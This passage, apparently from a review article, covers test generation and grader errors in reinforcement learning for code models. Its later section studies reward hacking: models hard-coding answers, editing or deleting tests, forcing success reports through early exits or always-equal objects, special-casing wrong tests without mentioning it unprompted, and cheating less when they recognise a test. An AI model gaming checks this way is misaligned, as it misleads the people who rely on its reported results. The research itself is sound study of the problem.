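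Later systems have a language model write one program that generates test inputs and another that checks whether each input obeys the problem's rules. They then get the expected answers by running correct programs written by people. *HARDTESTGEN* runs up to eight of these human-written programs on every input and keeps the answers when two programs agree on more than 90% of them.

Random inputs would soon reveal the fault in program B, which fails on most lists of even length, but they can miss rarer faults. In one contest problem, the task is to sum the distances from every node of a tree to its root. A program that follows each path separately runs fast enough on random trees, which are shallow, but takes far too long if the tree is one long chain. *HARDTESTGEN* therefore prompts a language model to imagine flawed solutions, work out where they would fail, and write a generator for such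 inputs.

On the hardest problems, a small model's programs that passed the tests in TACO, an earlier training set, were correct only 18% of the time. With *HARDTESTGEN*'s tests, this rose to 56%, so 44% of the rewarded programs were still wrong. The new tests also rejected fewer correct programs overall, and generating them with a language model cost about $0.23 per problem.

Many problems have more than one right answer, so comparing a program's output with a single expected answer would reject correct code. *HARDTESTGEN* and CodeContests+ use special checking programs for these problems, which make up about a quarter of *HARDTESTGEN*'s collection.

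A checker can also test properties that every correct output must have, even when nobody knows the right answer. For example, reversing the sign of every number in a list must reverse the sign of its median. Program B returns 3 for [1, 3, 2, 5] but −2 for [−1, −3, −2, −5], so it must be wrong on at least one of them. Program C satisfies this rule because it always returns 0. But it breaks a second rule, that at least half of the numbers must be less than or equal to the median and at least half must be greater than or equal to it. Program B satisfies the second rule, so the checker needs both rules to catch both programs.

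Another way to find gaps in tests is to plant a mistake and see whether the tests catch it. *Veritas* (2026) describes an audit of 106 tasks in DeepSWE, a benchmark for coding agents. In 36 of them, the reference patch still received full marks after one piece was removed. Rajan attacked almost the same set of tasks with deliberately wrong patches and found only nine whose tests accepted one. Planted omissions can evidently expose gaps that a model looking for shortcuts misses.

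Zhang, Yan and colleagues use faulty programs to guide the writing of new tests. A language model attempts each problem, and the researchers keep the programs that pass some but not all of the existing tests. The model then writes tests that the reference solution passes and at least one faulty program fails. The researchers group these tests by which faulty programs they catch and choose from every group, so that the suite doesn't contain many tests for the same mistake.

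Strengthening the tests of repository tasks is harder, because a new test can easily require behavior that only the reference patch has. According to *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), the SWE-ABS project added tests to SWE-bench Verified and then had to revise or remove some in 53 of the 500 tasks for this reason. Of 11,041 patches that had previously passed, 2,184 failed the revised tests.

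Rajan had a language model write tests to block known wrong patches, but 61.9% of the tests that gave a clear result failed on the reference fix. A second language model judged that the new tests had repaired seven of eight tasks, but running the tests confirmed only one repair. Every new test should therefore be run on both the reference fix and the wrong patch. With this check, Rajan produced working tests for 290 of 324 wrong patches in SWE-smith's data.

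Paying engineers to fix the tasks also helps, but it doesn't solve the problem. The maintainers of SWE-Bench Pro repaired or retired 480 of its 731 tasks in 404 engineer-hours, or about 50 minutes per task. When Rajan tried to pass the tests with wrong patches on 100 tasks from the new version, the attempt still succeeded on 23.

The software that runs the tests can also have bugs. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) proposes fuzzing it before training, which means giving it many varied wrong answers to see which ones it accepts. Ray built a deliberately faulty code grader that accepted 55% of the wrong programs in one series of tests, including some that printed the expected answer instead of returning it. Requiring a returned value reduced the rate to 26%, and adding hidden tests reduced it to zero.

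Ray planted these faults, so the percentages aren't evidence about graders in real use. Simple search procedures learned to exploit the faulty graders, but Ray didn't train a language model, so it is still untested whether fuzzing a grader leads to a better code model.

### Training a model to write tests

Rewarding a test-writing model for tests that the reference solution passes encourages trivial tests, such as checking a median function on [3, 1, 2]. Rewarding it only for tests that the reference solution passes and a wrong program fails is better in principle, but a weak model writes such tests so rarely that it learns almost nothing.

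*Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the two rewards in turn. One model learns both to solve problems and to write tests. It is first rewarded for any new test that agrees with the reference solution. Once about 75% of its tests agree, it is rewarded only for tests that the reference solution passes and one of its own recent wrong programs fails.

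A model of 7 billion parameters trained this way improved its single-attempt success rate on LiveCodeBench from 28.6% to 37.0%, while a copy fine-tuned on fixed examples of programs and tests reached 32.1%. Existing tests, rather than the generated ones, graded the model's programs during training. The result therefore suggests that learning to write tests helps a model to program, but we can't tell from it whether the generated tests would make a better reward.

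The generated tests did help to choose among finished programs. When the trained model wrote 32 programs for each problem and one test for each program, picking the program that passed the most tests raised its success rate to 48.8%. Xu and colleagues prove that, if at least one program is correct and the tests are independent, the chance of picking a wrong one is at most

(N − 1) exp(−K(δ − α)² / 2)

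where N is the number of programs and K the number of tests. α is the chance that a test disagrees with the reference solution, and δ is the chance that a test exposes the wrong program that is hardest to catch. The result holds when δ is greater than α. With 32 programs and 32 tests, the formula gives a value below 1 only if δ exceeds α by more than 0.46, so it guarantees little in an experiment of this size. But it does show why a test writer must both avoid wrong answers and find mistakes.

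### Do better tests train better models?

In several experiments, researchers trained copies of the same model with weaker or stronger tests, then compared the copies on tasks outside the training set. The scores below are percentages of problems solved in one attempt.

| Experiment | Model size and benchmark | Weaker tests | Stronger tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| *HARDTESTGEN* | 4 billion, LiveCodeBench (105 problems) | 37.0 | 39.4 |
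| Zhang, Yan and colleagues, without partial credit | 32 billion, LiveCodeBench | 65.4 | 67.8 |
| Liu and colleagues | 4 billion, SWE-bench Verified | 55.5 | 59.1 |
| Zhang, Xu and colleagues, faulty tasks removed or repaired | 9 billion, SWE-bench Verified | 60.2 | 62.6 |
| Zhang, Xu and colleagues, tests added as well | 9 billion, SWE-bench Verified | 62.6 | 62.6 |

In the *HARDTESTGEN* experiment, the model scored 38.5% before training and did worse after training on TACO's tests. The two trained models differed by less than three problems, which could easily be chance, but the gap was larger when they had ten attempts per problem (57.1% against 64.8%). Wang and colleagues also report that a 32-billion-parameter model did clearly better during training with the CodeContests+ tests than with the original ones.

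Zhang, Yan and colleagues, however, found that some earlier methods did no better than having a language model write the tests directly. On the same problems, tests written directly led to a score of 65.8, compared with 65.3 for the researchers' reimplementation of *HARDTESTGEN*'s method and 65.4 for the CodeContests+ tests. Only the tests designed around faulty programs and, to a lesser extent, those from another recent method did better. Since the researchers were comparing their own method with its rivals, an independent repeat would be valuable.

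Liu and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on repository tasks. They found that 5,351 of 17,861 training tasks gave full reward to a plausible but wrong patch. They strengthened the tests for 4,889 of these tasks, then trained one copy of the model on the original tests and another on the new ones. After 200 training steps, the copy trained on stronger tests scored 59.1%, higher than the other copy scored at any point in 350 steps. But the better copy solved fewer of its training tasks reliably, so a developer who looked only at the training reward would have preferred the other one.

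Zhang, Xu and colleagues tested the two kinds of error separately, running each experiment three times. They first replaced or repaired tasks whose tests reject correct code, keeping the number and difficulty of tasks the same. This raised scores by 2.4 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified and 2.7 on SWE-Bench Pro.

Discarding every task that the model never solves is a common shortcut, but it produced no consistent gain. It removes many faulty tasks, since 74% of the never-solved tasks had a test that rejects correct code. But never-solved tasks had almost no effect on training, because every attempt at them earned 0. Faulty tasks that the model sometimes solves do affect training, and they supplied about a fifth of the groups from which it learned.

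Adding tests to catch wrong patches made no detectable difference, which appears to conflict with Liu and colleagues' result. But the new tests covered only 143 of the 512 training tasks and caught about a quarter of the wrong patches, whereas Liu and colleagues strengthened the tests for every task in their comparison. Their experiment is therefore a better test of the effect of strengthening weak tests, though they ran it only once. Rajan cites a preregistered comparison on short Python exercises that found a difference of only 0.20 points.

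The benchmarks may also understate the benefit. SWE-bench Verified's own tests are thin enough that some wrong patches pass, so a model that has stopped writing such patches may score no higher than one that still writes them, and could even score lower.

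## How grading errors change what the model learns

Stronger tests helped in some of these experiments and made no detectable difference in others, partly because a grader's error rate poorly predicts what a model will learn from it. Random grading errors mostly slow training down, but a grader that makes the same mistake whenever a program has a certain feature can teach the model to produce that feature, even if the mistake is rare at first.

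### Random errors

Suppose a grader rejects each correct program with probability n and accepts each wrong one with probability f, regardless of what the code looks like. Correct programs then earn 1 − n on average and wrong ones earn f. The gap between them is

J = (1 − n) − f = 1 − f − n

Youden's index is the fraction of correct programs that a grader rewards minus the fraction of wrong programs that it rewards. It is 1 for a perfect grader, 0 for one that does no better than chance, and negative for one that rewards wrong programs at a higher rate than correct ones.

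In the first section's example, 40% of the programs are correct, n = 0.1 and f = 0.3, so J = 0.6 and the average reward is 0.54. A correct program has an average advantage of 0.9 − 0.54 = +0.36, and a wrong one has 0.3 − 0.54 = −0.24. With a perfect grader, the advantages would be +0.6 and −0.4. The grading errors multiply both advantages by J, which weakens the push towards correct code but doesn't reverse it.

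Rad and colleagues derive a formula for the speed of learning on a single task. If p is the share of the model's programs that are wrong, then in the simplest version of their model

dp/dt = −η (J / σ) p²(1 − p)²

where η is the size of the training steps and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Everything on the right except J is positive, so wrong programs die out if J is above zero and take over if it is below. If J is 0.5, training takes roughly twice as long as with a perfect grader but ends in the same place.

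They tested this by training a model of 3 billion parameters on 10,239 Python problems and flipping the test verdicts at random. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of a separate set of problems in one attempt. These are its scores after two passes through the training problems, averaged over five runs:

| False positive rate f | False negative rate n | J | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
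| 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 13.4% |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The direction of learning changed where the formula predicts. The model still learned something when the grader wrongly rejected 70% of correct programs, but training with a grader slightly worse than random guessing almost destroyed its ability to program. The runs were too short to show whether the models trained with noisy graders would eventually have caught up.

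False positives did more damage than false negatives at the same J. The σ in the formula may be part of the reason. At the start, the grader with f = 0.7 rewards about 74% of all programs, and the one with n = 0.7 rewards fewer than 4%. The standard deviations are about 0.44 and 0.19, so dividing by them makes the early steps more than twice as large with the second grader. (Near the end of training the formula favours the grader with no false negatives, but these runs stopped long before that.)

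The prediction that noise affects only the speed of learning also depends on the training method. Many developers add a KL penalty, which discourages the model from moving far from its starting point. Rad and colleagues show that training then settles where the reward and the penalty balance. A lower J weakens the reward's effect, so the model settles at a lower accuracy however long it trains.

### How much noise a model tolerates

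Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 374 MBPP exercises, each with three tests, and used the share of tests passed as the reward. In their main experiment, the software sometimes swapped passes and failures in all the test results for a group of programs. It made this choice separately each time the model was given a task.

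With no noise, the model's average score late in training was 0.890 on 90 other exercises. Inverting up to 20% of the groups lowered the score by less than one percentage point, and inverting 30% lowered it by about two. The score dropped substantially at 40%. These estimates are rough, since the 95% confidence interval at 20% noise runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

Inverting a whole group does fairly little harm because it exactly reverses every advantage in the group. If this happens to 20% of groups, the average advantage is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 times the correct one. Noise that affects individual programs can instead move a wrong program above a correct one in the same group. With 10% noise, the final score was 0.883 when the software inverted whole groups, 0.863 when it inverted all the results of individual programs, and 0.852 when it inverted individual test results, compared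 with 0.884 at the same point without noise. J is 0.8 in all three noisy cases, so it doesn't explain the difference, although some of these figures come from only two runs.

Some of the improvement was unrelated to correctness. A reply without a properly marked block of code received −0.25, and the noise did not affect this penalty. The untrained model often reached its length limit before finishing its answer, so the penalty would have trained it to finish even if the grader had been useless at judging correctness.

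Plesner and colleagues also replaced the tests with a language model that read each program and predicted which tests it would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the trained model reached a best score of 0.871, against 0.900 with real tests. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at 0.704 and then declined to 0.652, while the scores the judge gave it kept rising. There was only one run with each judge, and the researchers don't claim to know what went wrong. But the model may have learned to produce programs that the small judge wrongly approves, which would explain why its reward rose as its real score fell.

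Some models tolerate random noise less well than the theory suggests. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that a 7-billion-parameter model still learned mathematics well when the rewards were inverted for 40% of the questions. An 8-billion-parameter model collapsed at 30%, although J was still 0.4.

### A worked example of systematic errors

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) defines a grading error as random if it depends only on whether the answer is correct, and as systematic if it also depends on the task and on other features of the answer. For example, a test suite that includes no lists of even length makes a systematic error, because it always accepts a median function that is wrong only for those lists.

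To see why this matters, suppose that a model's programs for one task are of three types. At the start, 20% are correct, 20% are wrong but always pass, and 60% are wrong and always fail. Let each type's share grow in proportion to its reward minus the average reward:

rate of growth = share × (reward − average reward)

Biologists use this rule, the replicator equation, to describe natural selection. The average reward starts at 0.4, so both types that pass grow at the same relative rate while the third shrinks. The two passing types began with equal shares, so each ends up as half of the programs. The average reward rises to 1, but only 50% of the programs are correct.

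If the grader also rejects 10% of correct programs, their average reward is 0.9, while wrong programs that pass still receive 1, so training gradually favors those wrong programs. The table shows the share of correct programs in both cases and, for comparison, with a grader that has the same initial error rates but makes its mistakes at random. Time is in arbitrary units.

| Time | Correct, one wrong type always passes | Correct, with 10% of correct programs also rejected | Average reward in that second case | Correct, with random errors (f = 0.25, n = 0.1) |
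|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% | 0.38 | 20% |
| 3 | 47% | 39% | 0.88 | 64% |
| 10 | 50% | 27% | 0.97 | 99% |
| 30 | 50% | 5% | 1.00 | 100% |

In the second case, correctness nearly doubles and then falls towards zero. At the start, a quarter of the wrong programs pass, so f is 0.25 and J is 0.65, as with the random grader. But training removes the wrong programs that fail and leaves the ones that pass, which drives f towards 1. Correctness begins to fall when f reaches 0.9 and J reaches zero. The sign of J still gives the direction of learning at any moment, but a developer can't use a value measured before training to predict how training will end. With random errors, f stays at 0.25 because all wrong programs are equally likely to pass.

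The even split in the first case may not hold. Rad and colleagues show that the usual training method favours the more common of two equally rewarded types, so a wrong program that passes could completely replace correct ones if the model wrote it more often than them at the start.

In the second case, the average reward climbs from 0.38 to almost 1, and a developer watching it sees no sign of trouble. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves that this problem is general. The proof assumes that the grader accepts every correct program. It compares a world where every accepted program is correct with one where the grader gives the same verdicts but some accepted programs are wrong. Training proceeds the same way and leaves the same records in both worlds, so no monitoring tool that uses only those records can tell them apart. Distinguishing them requires outside information,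 such as an expert's audit of some accepted programs.

Moya and colleagues also show how correctness can fall even if the grader never rejects a correct program. Let p be the share of all programs that the grader accepts, and q the share of accepted programs that are wrong. Correct programs make up p(1 − q) of the total, which falls whenever

p × (rate of increase of q) > (1 − q) × (rate of increase of p)

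For example, if p rises from 0.80 to 0.85 while q rises from 0.25 to 0.35, the average reward rises by five percentage points but correctness drops from 60% to about 55%. This can't happen in the three-type example without false negatives, because the two types that pass always grow together. In a real model, all programs come from the same parameters, so an update that makes correct programs more probable may raise the probability of some similar but wrong programs even more. The more often the model writes those wrong programs, the more they contribute to later updates.

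### Delay, plateau or collapse

Egashira and colleagues tested such errors on sums like 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, whose answers software can always check. They added one fault at a time to a perfect grader and trained two models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, for up to 500 steps. Before training, both models answered about 20% correctly. The table shows the percentage of new sums that each trained model solved in one attempt.

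| Grader used in training | Qwen3 | OLMo3 |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts half of wrong answers, at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects half of correct answers, at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects correct answers that use a common formula marker | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
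| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Random errors and systematic false negatives mostly delayed learning. A model can get around a systematic false negative by avoiding whatever triggers it. In an extreme test, the grader rejected every answer in English. Qwen3 learned to reply in Chinese, while OLMo3 learned to insert repetitive English words that confused the language detector. Both then improved at arithmetic.

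Systematic false positives were much worse. When the grader accepted approximate answers, almost every answer earned the reward by about step 50, so the model had little reason to become more accurate. The two trigger words, "certainly" and "python", produced very different results because the models learned more than the words themselves. The model could begin an answer with "Certainly" and still do a proper calculation. With "python", it stopped calculating and wrote something that looked like Python code, followed by an invented output.

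Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with the conditional advantage. They take all the starting model's answers that contain the trigger and average the advantages that a perfect grader would have given them. A positive value means that answers with the trigger are more often correct than the rest. They then trained a separate model on each of 51 three-word triggers. Four of these illustrate the pattern:

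| Trigger phrase | Answers containing it at the start | Conditional advantage | Final share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |

The last two phrases are about equally bad signs, but the rarer one made almost no difference. The more common one ruined the model, which ended up repeating its instructions over and over. This fits the tendency of the more common of two rewarded behaviours to become dominant, because a model that has learned to get the reward through correct arithmetic doesn't need the phrase.

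A lower error rate didn't always make a grader safer. The researchers halved the range of approximate answers the grader accepted by allowing only those that were too high or only those that were too low. Fewer wrong answers passed at the start, but the results were worse, especially for OLMo3, probably because the reward now pushed every answer in one direction. The fault's reliability also mattered, since the models ignored "python" and learned almost normally when it earned the false reward only half the time.

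Using the perfect grader on one step in ten largely fixed the runs that would otherwise have stalled at a mediocre level. For "python", the model still collapsed at that rate, but using the perfect grader on every second step was enough to prevent it.

The researchers repeated the main results with three random seeds and found the same pattern in a 32-billion-parameter model. However, all of these experiments used arithmetic with planted faults, and real test suites are unlikely to contain anything as blatant as a password. The effect also depended on the starting model. A small model already trained to follow instructions never wrote "python", so the fault had no effect on it.

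### Training on a leaky test suite

In the preregistered comparison that Rajan cites, Zhang studied the faults that a real test suite already had. The main analyses were fixed before Zhang saw the results. Zhang trained one copy of a small code model on 250 MBPP exercises with the original tests and another on the same exercises with a much larger suite, with five runs of 400 steps for each suite. Both copies were then scored on 292 other problems with the stricter kind of test.

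The copy trained on the weak tests earned 8.37 percentage points more reward during training but was 0.20 points behind on the new problems, and the data make a gap above 0.75 points unlikely. Zhang had decided in advance that a gap below 1.5 points would count as no worse. But training improved the models by only about two or three points on MBPP and less on the other problems, so a gap of 0.75 points would still be roughly a third of the gain.

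The share of rewarded programs that failed the larger suite stayed at about 15% from the first quarter of training to the last. It should have grown if the model had been learning to exploit the weak tests. It didn't grow in two other model families either, even in fresh runs of 800 steps, although the experiment in one of those families was too weak to rule out a modest rise.

The models also seem to have written these kinds of wrong programs before training. Zhang sampled new programs from the untrained models and checked for eleven recurring mistakes. Among the programs that passed the weak tests but failed the larger suite, nine of the eleven mistakes were at least as common as after training. This helps explain why Zhang's audit before training predicted so well where the false rewards would go (rank correlation 0.80). For the most productive mistake, all 55 confirmed wrong programs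 were different, so the model hadn't settled on a single wrong program.

The models are small, with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and the exercises take a few lines of code. The leak could have harmed training, because in 12% to 14% of the groups with any passing program, every program that passed the weak tests failed the larger suite. In those groups, training reinforced only programs that were wrong or at least suspect.

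### Inherited or amplified?

Researchers disagree about where incorrect programs that pass grading come from. Some think training only preserves what the starting model already wrote. Others think it makes such programs more common than they would otherwise be, or teaches the model tricks it hardly ever used before.

The case for inheritance has some mathematics behind it. With a KL penalty of weight β, the best possible policy is

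π*(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) exp(R(x, y) / β)

where π₀ is the starting model, x the task, y a program and R its reward. Two programs with the same reward are multiplied by the same factor, so their ratio never changes. Training then works like a filter. If the starting model writes 30 correct programs, 10 wrong ones that pass and 60 that fail, perfect filtering leaves 75% correct and 25% wrong. The wrong share of the programs that pass is a quarter both before and after.

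Even pure filtering changes what a user gets. Wrong programs that pass have risen from 10% of the output to 25%, and the grader can't detect any of the remaining mistakes. This may explain much of what Wen and colleagues found with student programmers, since their reward filtered out the wrong programs that failed two easy tests.

Real training departs from this ideal because all tasks share the same parameters. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, studied the effect by training a tiny model, of about 100,000 parameters, on the 64 products from 2 × 2 to 9 × 9. Each answer was one of the 100 two-digit strings, so the researchers could calculate every probability exactly. In every case, the grader accepted the right answer and one particular wrong answer to each problem. The researchers varied how many problems had the same wrong answer accepted, from one to all 64.

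Before training, about 13% of the answers that would earn a reward were wrong. With the group comparison commonly used in code training, this share fell by 10 percentage points when each problem had its own wrong answer, and rose by 66 points when all the problems had the same one. It began to rise once about 27% of the problems shared a wrong answer. Training with graders that accept equally many wrong answers could therefore either reduce or increase the model's mistakes.

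The explanation is that every problem pulls on the same parameters. A problem that accepts the wrong answer makes the model more likely to give it everywhere, and a problem that rejects it makes the model less likely to. To check this, Li and colleagues gave each problem its own separate copy of the model, and the number of problems sharing a wrong answer then stopped mattering. They also derive an approximate rule. For a wrong answer h, let

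u = (sum of w over the problems that accept h) / (sum of w over all problems)

where w is the probability that the model gives h on a problem, multiplied by how strongly an update on that problem affects the one in question. The other problems push h up, relative to the correct answer, when u is larger than the share of all answers that currently earn a reward. That share rises as the model improves, so training can amplify a mistake early on and suppress it later.

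Step size also affects whether wrong answers spread. With another common optimiser and small steps, results varied widely when a wrong answer was accepted on every problem, and the share of wrong answers fell in about half of the ten runs. With steps three times as large, the share rose in all ten, usually by a lot. With the largest steps, even a wrong answer accepted on only one problem spread.

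A second experiment compared two repairs to the grader that removed the same number of errors. One made the grader reject a wrong answer it had accepted on every problem, and the other made it reject wrong answers that had each passed on only one problem. The first repair led to 98.7% accuracy and the second to 90.9%, and with larger steps the gap grew to 38 percentage points. For a code grader, this suggests fixing a bug that lets empty output pass on every task before adding missing edge cases to individual exercises.

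This may reconcile some of the findings. The missing tests in Zhang's suite differ from exercise to exercise, so a mistake that passes on one usually earns no reward on the next. Deliberate exploits, such as overwriting the tests, can work on every task. Gupta and Joshi describe experiments in which two of eight models learned to overwrite a test program through reinforcement learning alone. A model can't learn a trick it never tries, but it can go from using one very rarely to using it most of the time, and can then carry the trick over to tasks where it had never tried it.

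Li and colleagues call their account a hypothesis because nobody has measured how widely wrong answers are shared in a real code-training set. Their account also doesn't fully fit Zhang's results, in which the share of mistakes accepted on only one task stayed flat when it should have fallen. A two-layer model that answers in two digits may not behave much like a code model, whose mistakes on different tasks are similar rather than identical.

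Inheritance therefore seems more likely when each grader fault affects only one task, training is short, and a KL penalty keeps the model near its starting point. Amplification seems more likely when the same habit earns the reward on many tasks, the starting model already has that habit, and honest solutions are hard to find. Gupta and Joshi compared the studies and similarly concluded that the harm depends mainly on whether the model can find and reproduce the error. They also note that errors a model can exploit still lack a theory like the one based on J, and that 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family.

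### Acceptance and clean runs

Some of the errors in user acceptance are close to random. People accept more suggestions in the evening than during working hours, and some people accept far more than others regardless of the code's quality. Training on enough data can average these errors out, but the model learns more slowly.

Other grading errors depend on features of the output that the model controls. People can miss a mistake because the explanation sounds confident, or accept a short, obvious line because it is easy to check. The model can use these features on almost any task. If they get wrong code approved often enough, they resemble the trigger words in Egashira and colleagues' experiment much more than the scattered gaps in Zhang's tests. However, users' errors are less consistent than a planted fault, and the models did not learn to exploit a trigger that worked only half the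 time.

A reward for clean runs has no such protection. A handler that catches every exception and returns 0 gets the reward on practically every task, every time, and no task discourages it. By Li and colleagues' rule, u is then 1, so the pressure from other tasks favours the handler until every program earns the reward. If the model wraps the handler around a real attempt, the handler is like "Certainly", and correctness would probably stall because any attempt earns the full reward. If the model stops attempting the task and just returns a default value, the handler is like "python", and correctness would collapse. No published experiment has trained a code model with clean runs as the only reward, so this remains a prediction from simpler cases.

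A program that just returns a default value can run without errors, but it would fail most of a task's tests. An incomplete test suite can therefore be a much safer reward than error-free execution, even when both have the same false positive rate on a given batch of programs.

Cursor's experience with Composer is the closest thing to a field test. The agent had two ways of avoiding a penalty, and both could work on almost any task. Unlike a program that hides its own error, they left visible traces in the form of broken tool calls and missing edits.

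## Models that cheat the tests

Program B, the median function that is wrong for lists of even length, is a real attempt at the task, but it can pass a test suite that has too few cases to catch its mistake. Other programs pass by exploiting the grading. For example, a program might recognise a test input and return the expected answer, or stop the test software before it can record a failure. Researchers often call this kind of reward hacking "cheating", though the word doesn't imply that the model intends to deceive anyone. Training is especially likely to amplify such a trick because the same trick can work on many tasks.

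### Four kinds of cheating

The simplest method is hard-coding, where the program contains the expected answers. A median function that returned 2 for [3, 1, 2], 2.5 for [1, 3, 2, 5] and 0 for everything else would pass both tests from the first section.

An agent that can edit files may change or delete a failing test, or alter the program that runs the tests. It can also leave the tests alone and force a report of success. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) studied three such tricks in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*: ending the test run early with a signal that means success, returning an object that counts as equal to anything, and adding a settings file that makes failures show up as passes.

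Finally, an agent can recover the solution that the task builder removed. Cursor released Composer 2.5 in May 2026 after training it on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as the previous version. Some of these tasks required Composer to rewrite a feature that another agent had deleted from a working project. *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes two workarounds. In one, Composer found a cache left behind by a type checker, worked out the file format, and recovered the deleted function's signature (its name and the inputs it takes). In the other, it decompiled leftover Java files to reconstruct a third-party programming interface. Cursor found both with monitoring agents but hasn't published how often they occurred.

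Models also often recover known fixes on benchmarks built from public projects. Naman Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes how Cursor had an AI auditor read 731 attempts at SWE-Bench Pro tasks by Claude Opus 4.8. In 63% of the successful attempts, Opus had retrieved the known fix, usually from the public web. When Cursor removed the project history and restricted internet access, the success rate fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. Retrieved fixes made up about 55 points of the original score (63% of 87.1), but it dropped by only 14 points, so Opus could apparently have solved about three quarters of those tasks without retrieving the fix. Composer 2.5's success rate fell further, from 74.7% to 54.0%.

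A model rewarded for finding a published fix gets less practice at writing code, and searching won't help it build a feature that nobody has written yet. The code it finds may still be correct, and a programmer who finds and uses a published fix is doing the job well.

### Tasks that only a cheat can pass

Counting wrong programs that pass the tests is a poor way to measure cheating, because many of them are honest mistakes. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 30 large programming tasks, from a JSON parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could see tests of each feature separately, while hidden tests combined the features as a real user would. Every leading agent did almost perfectly on the visible tests but worse on the hidden ones, and the gap was larger for smaller models. Zhao and colleagues treat the gap as a measure of reward hacking, but an agent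 that honestly tried and failed to make the features work together would produce the same gap.

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, avoid the problem by making the tests impossible to pass honestly. They change the tests for ordinary tasks so that they contradict the specification. In one problem about counting integers, the correct answer for one input is 2, but the altered test requires 3. Any program that passes must therefore violate the specification. The model is told to follow the specification, and to stop and explain if a test is wrong. Some tasks have a single wrong test, while others have two tests that require different results for the same input.

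GPT-5 passed 76% of the repository tasks with a single wrong test and 54% of those with contradictory tests, but only 2.9% of contest problems with a single wrong test. On the contradictory repository tasks, Claude models and Qwen3-Coder cheated mostly by editing the tests, despite an explicit instruction not to. GPT-5 and o3 used a wider range of methods, such as counting how often the tests had called a function so that the function could return a different answer the second time.

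These rates describe behaviour on tasks that have no honest solution, so they greatly overstate how often models cheat in ordinary work. A single wrong test is also somewhat ambiguous, because a model may take it as evidence of what the maintainers want. In one case, Claude Opus 4.1 justified matching the wrong test as backward compatibility. That excuse doesn't work when two tests contradict each other, because a model can pass both only by interfering with the tests or making the program behave inconsistently.

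*Truthgate* (Ghosh, November 2026) tested newer Claude models on the contest problems from ImpossibleBench. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 21.7% of the impossible tasks, compared with 2.8% for the stronger Opus 5.5 and 1.7% for the smaller Haiku 5.5. All the passes were on tasks with a single wrong test, where Sonnet passed 43%. The models passed by adding a special case to the program for the input in the wrong test, and none of them left an edited test behind.

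Of 55 cheats that Ghosh examined, 16 were in the model's first version of the program, before it had run any tests, so repeated failure doesn't seem to have caused the cheating. When Ghosh asked for a final report, the models disclosed the special case all 55 times. But Sonnet and Opus never mentioned it unprompted in their 52 cheats, so a user who didn't ask would probably have had to find it in the code.

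### Whether newer models cheat less

Anthropic publishes figures on its own impossible coding tasks in its system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Two secondary sources give results for three models from 2026. *Reward Hacking*, a web summary of the Claude Mythos Preview system card, compares that model with Opus 4.6, and AllThings.How reports the figures for Opus 4.7.

| Model | Cheating rate | Rate with an instruction not to cheat |
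|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 45.0% | 12.5% |

Without the instruction, the newer models cheated about as often as Opus 4.6, but with it they cheated much less. All six figures are multiples of 2.5%, so the test may have had as few as 40 attempts, and the smaller differences may be due to chance.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of the same model, reports that the model successfully cheated in training at or near the lowest rate of any recent model. The result is encouraging, but it comes from Anthropic's own training tasks and depends on what its monitoring can detect. Tasks that are harder to cheat on would also lower the rate of successful cheating, even if the model tried just as often.

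The next version, Fable 5.2, seems to cheat less still. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) reports an average rate of about 10% on an unfinished benchmark of tasks with tempting shortcuts, against about 30% for Opus 5.5, the next best. Opus 5.5 cheated on only 2.8% of Ghosh's tasks, so cheating rates depend as much on the benchmark as on the model. On one task, Fable 5.2's rate fell from 34% to 7% when peralice added a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line only lowered Fable 5.1's rate from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2's low cheating rate may therefore come partly from recognising when it is being tested. It still cheated on an ordinary benchmark task with a weakness in its grading. These experiments took only a couple of days, and peralice calls the findings very tentative.

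Jain found a clear trend in the opposite direction for retrieved answers. Sealing the environment lowered the SWE-Bench Pro score by less than one point for Opus 4.6, but by 14.1 points for the newer Opus 4.8. OpenAI's models generally had smaller drops. Recent Claude models have probably become better both at obeying a rule against cheating and at finding answers they haven't been told to leave alone.

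### How rewards teach it

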